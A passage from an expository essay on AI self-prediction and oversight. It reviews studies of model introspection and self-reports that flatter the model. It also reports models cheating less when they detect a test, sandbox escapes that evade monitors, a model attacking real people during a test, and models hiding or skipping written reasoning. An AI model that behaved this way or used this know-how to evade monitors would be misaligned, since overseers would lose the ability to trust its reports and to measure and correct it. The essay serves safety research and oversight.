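Similarly, a self-improving AI may be able to build a more capable successor without being able to guarantee that it is safe. Developers can test whether a new system is more capable by giving it harder problems, and neither Löb's theorem nor algorithmic information theory prevents each generation from solving more of them than the last. Safety in untested situations is harder to guarantee. A system that reasons by proof can't certify that all its successors' proofs will be right unless they use a weaker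 proof system than its own, or someone outside keeps a checker that none of them can change.

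## Language models asked to predict their own behavior

Developers who cannot prove that a new system is safe in untested situations could ask it what it would do in them. Language models answer such questions fluently. A model might reply that it would never lie to please a customer. The answer is useful only if the model can predict its own behavior accurately, and asking is most useful if the model can do this better than an outsider can.

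The theorems don't settle how accurately a language model can predict its own behavior. Wolpert proved that no device can infallibly predict its own answer, but a model could still be right nearly every time about what it will do next week. Researchers therefore have to measure self-prediction by comparing a model's forecast of its own behavior with what it then does. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they asked models to predict very different things.

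### More than an outsider could know

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict features of their own responses. They found that a model predicted its own behavior better than other models trained on the same record of that behavior. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note that a model could do this by internally simulating its own response, which an outside model cannot do as well.

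In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows her the thermometer. If she then correctly reports a fever, she has learned about her own body by a method that anyone else in the room could have used.

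One experiment tested whether language models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Four models each wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Other models shown the same request and sentence judged the temperature just as well, and no model did better than guessing.

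How well a model reports its own sampling temperature is weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. Software normally applies the temperature after the network has calculated the probabilities for the next word, so the network gets no direct signal of it.

### Looking a few words ahead

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models about things that the network itself determines. They write π(a | s) for the probability that a model continues the text s with the word a. If f is some feature of this behavior, such as the second word of a response, a model is f-introspective if it can accurately compute f(π(a | s), s) without writing out any reasoning. A model that could write first would only have to produce the response and look at it. The researchers set four tasks:

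- Predict one particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own response to a prompt.
- Predict which of two actions the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing.
- Work out which of five similar questions led to a given response by the model.
- Write ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On the first task, ten models named the right word between 38 and 60 percent of the time. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it. If models had no advantage in predicting themselves, a difference this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.021).

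For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

Suppose a model chooses the first action 80 percent of the time after reasoning. If it predicts 70 percent, the divergence is about 0.03. If it chooses that action only 40 percent of the time when it answers immediately, without reasoning, the divergence is about 0.33. GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

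But the model may have predicted its choice by thinking harder about the dilemma rather than by knowing anything about itself. Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking it to predict its choice made it spread its attention more evenly over the text. This shift accounted for 24 percent of the change in its answer, and they suggest it led to a more careful analysis. The guessing game has a similar weakness. Two people from the same town might guess each other's clues easily because they have the same associations, even if neither knows much about their own thinking.

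### Clues in the input

Singh and colleagues tested whether apparent introspection needs any access to a model's internal states. In one kind of experiment, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads sentences, such as a parent's remarks to a crying baby, and use that activity to sort the sentences into two groups. The model then sees some sentences labeled by group and has to label new ones. Success looks like introspection because the labels come from the model's own activity.

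But the activity also depends on what the sentences say. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numerical form of the words before the network had processed them, and these classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions. When the researchers constructed labels that were based on the model's activity but unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

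They found the same in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which a model that knows Paris is the capital of France reads text claiming that the capital is Rome. The model had to predict which of three groups its internal response belonged to. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time on one version of this task. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57 percent of the time. The classifier learned from more examples than the model did, but its result still shows that the input contains enough information to match the model's accuracy.

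Another kind of experiment does require internal access. Researchers at Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a Claude model's internal activity, and the model sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four openly available models, but added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. The models often reported an intervention in those trials too. They seem to detect that something is unusual, but not whether anyone has altered their internal activity. The Claude models may do better, but only Anthropic could run the original test on them.

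Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation, meaning that part of the model represents the model's own states rather than just using them. This matters for whether models introspect the way people are thought to, but an overseer doesn't need it, just as people rely on smoke detectors that don't represent fire.

### Nine tests of self-knowledge

An overseer usually cares more about how often a model will cheat, lie or give in across many situations than about its next response. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this about themselves, using nine existing evaluations of behaviors including demographic bias, lying under pressure, blackmail, and breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer. They evaluated six small to mid-sized models and three leading ones from mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).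 They ran each leading model with and without reasoning before it answered, for a total of twelve entries.

One evaluation tests whether a model can predict its own sycophancy. The model answers multiple-choice questions on several subjects, such as astronomy, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject, and the model has to predict these rates. The score is the correlation r between predicted and actual rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. When Llama 3.3 70B had only a description of the situation, it predicted a rate of zero for every subject, so its predictions did not identify the subjects in which it was most likely to give in.

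The table shows average scores across models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record | +0.28 |
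| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | None about this model | +0.53 |

Low scores would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing special for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own as

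1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 percent. The share was only about 4 percent for accuracy on exam questions, since most models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, although that test covered only seven situations. At least some of the tests therefore involved behavior that a model could not fully predict from how other models behave on average.

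Several comparisons suggest that the models had no special knowledge of their own behavior. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself, even when the researchers also removed every "you" from the description of the situation. When models had the exact questions, their answers fitted their own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior (+0.27 against +0.25). Six models also each read every model's record, with the names attached, and did no better with their own than with the others'.

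The models may have been able to predict their behavior but deliberately misreported it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, so it never has to admit to any particular one. The technique revealed nothing, and a prompt in slang stopped one model's denials in one evaluation but did not work on the others. The researchers accept that they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

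One result could reflect a little self-knowledge. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions added some information that the behavior of other models did not contain, with a partial correlation of +0.12. But the model may have read the questions well without using any knowledge of itself.

The average behavior of other models is the best predictor, but someone has to run the test on those models first, so it can't replace self-reports in situations that nobody can test. The average is more useful to an overseer who has results for similar models but can't yet measure the new one.

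The leading models did not report on themselves noticeably better than the small ones. The difference was +0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The leading models did show some signs of a better understanding of AI assistants in general. More capable models released since then may do better.

### Answers that flatter the model

Asking a model about itself changes its answer, usually in its own favor. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact questions. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves.

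This flattery doesn't always make the self-report less accurate. In a test of whether models choose an answer they believe is wrong because it earns more points, their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high on average, while their predictions about themselves were only 2 percentage points too low. More often, though, the self-predictions were the less accurate ones. In an evaluation that pressures models to use a forbidden tool, they underestimated how often they would use it by 42 percentage points.

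Part of the explanation seems to be that models answer "would you" questions by stating a policy. They often said that they would not do something and gave a rate of exactly zero. When asked about AI agents in general, the same models more often estimated a frequency. Similarly, a person who says "I don't speed" may mean that she disapproves of speeding, but if asked about other drivers, she would be more likely to estimate how often they speed.

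### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They measured how much more often a model claims a trait when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". For example, a model might claim to enjoy leadership in 70 percent of its answers when that takes a "yes" and in 50 percent when it takes a "no", a gap of 20 points. The gap varies a lot between models. The researchers trained four models on their own answers and then had them predict their gaps on new topics.

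Training improved all four models' predictions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash went from a correlation of −0.17 to +0.72. But it also changed how the models answered. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85).

The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Let G(M) be the model that results from training the original model on M's record. They need a model M for which G(M) behaves just as M does, because the record is then still true after the training. This is like finding an election forecast that stays correct after voters hear it. Gemma 4 31B came close in one round because its gaps moved by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Further rounds might bring other models closer, but repeated retraining need not converge, just as the traffic app's forecasts alternated forever.

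Training on rates also helped with only some evaluations, and it did not consistently improve predictions from exact questions. Some apparent gains arose because training made a model more like other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. On the bias evaluation, for example, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22, but the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13.

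### Why the results differ

Another experiment by Blandfort and Pawar helps reconcile the studies. Like Binder, they trained models to predict features of their next response, such as the second word. Accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34 to 70 percent for Qwen3 30B, while always guessing the most common answer would score about 43 percent. But the training hardly improved the models' descriptions of their general tendencies. Llama's correlation on plain self-reports went from +0.18 to +0.19.

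Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. A network that reads a prompt has already begun to compute its response, so training only has to connect that information to the answer about itself, but a tendency across hundreds of situations does not appear in any single computation. Similarly, a woman can find out what she is about to say by starting the sentence in her head, but her colleagues may know better than she does how often she interrupts.

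On this account, Binder's models and those in Naphade and colleagues' study had an advantage because they could partly work out the response they were asked about. Song and colleagues asked about a setting that the network doesn't compute, and Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies, so the models in those studies couldn't do this.

The definition matters too, because Naphade and colleagues compare a model with other models, while an overseer with access to the model can run it and read the fifth word it writes. Song and colleagues' standard would count that as a third party's method, and it takes little more effort than asking the model. Self-prediction would help the overseer most in situations she can't create, such as a real war or a year of unsupervised work, but models have shown the least self-knowledge in those situations.

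The theorems don't explain any of this failure. Wolpert's theorem concerns a device asked about the answer it is currently giving, whereas these models predicted what they would do in separate runs. Outsiders with the same information predicted the models at least as well as the models predicted themselves, so the difficulty isn't specific to self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar think models learn what AI assistants are like from text about assistants, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. A model that could look up a log of its past behavior might accurately report how often it behaves in a given way without introspection.

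### Models that recognize a test

If self-reports are unreliable, overseers have to rely on watching what a model does in tests, which works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

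This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits another of the blogger's observations, that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of a set of artificial tests yet did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the episodes of one test, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's figure is 43 percent, but it is based on a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and counted cases where treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures for three earlier Anthropic models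 were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior.

How much a model changes its behavior when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Suppose a model cheats on 34 percent of tasks in ordinary use and 7 percent when it believes it is being tested. If it recognizes 96 percent of tests, the tests will show a cheating rate of about 8 percent, less than a quarter of the true one. But if it behaves the same either way, its suspicions don't distort the measurement. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use would also cheat about equally often in both settings.

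Models can be dangerously wrong about whether a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the people involved as simulated.

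### Reasoning that leaves no text

Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering or acting. It is now common for one AI to monitor another's reasoning and actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

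One of these properties is that hard problems require written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers a wider range of tasks, gives a rough estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

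Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although this is still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this without being instructed.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all episodes. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps, so monitoring still works best when causing harm is complicated.

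In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent systems to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

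Naphade and colleagues point out that a model able to foresee its next few words could steer away from any that a monitor would flag. Models already show some of this self-knowledge, but they mostly lack the kind that would be more useful to overseers.

### Which of these failures are reactions

Three of these failures resemble the case of the driver who drove more carefully after learning what an insurance agent expected of him. Fable 5.2 cheated less when a prompt mentioned a test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that they were being monitored. A model trained on its own record changed its behavior. A model that behaves better under observation can make the overseer's forecast too optimistic, even if it isn't trying to prove the forecast wrong.

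If a subject reacts to a forecast, the usual remedy is to keep the forecast secret. For overseers, this means making tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work, which gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests. Overseers can measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test by running the same task with and without a hint that it is one. They can also study records of real use, where there is no test to recognize, but any harm they find there will already have happened.

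Secrecy doesn't help with the other failures. A model that knows little about its own tendencies would know no more if nobody were watching, and GPT-6 Astra can solve long problems without written steps whether or not it is monitored. Both failures come from how developers currently train and build models. New training methods could make self-reports more accurate, and overseers may learn to read internal activity well enough to depend less on text. No theorem in this field rules out either improvement, but AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
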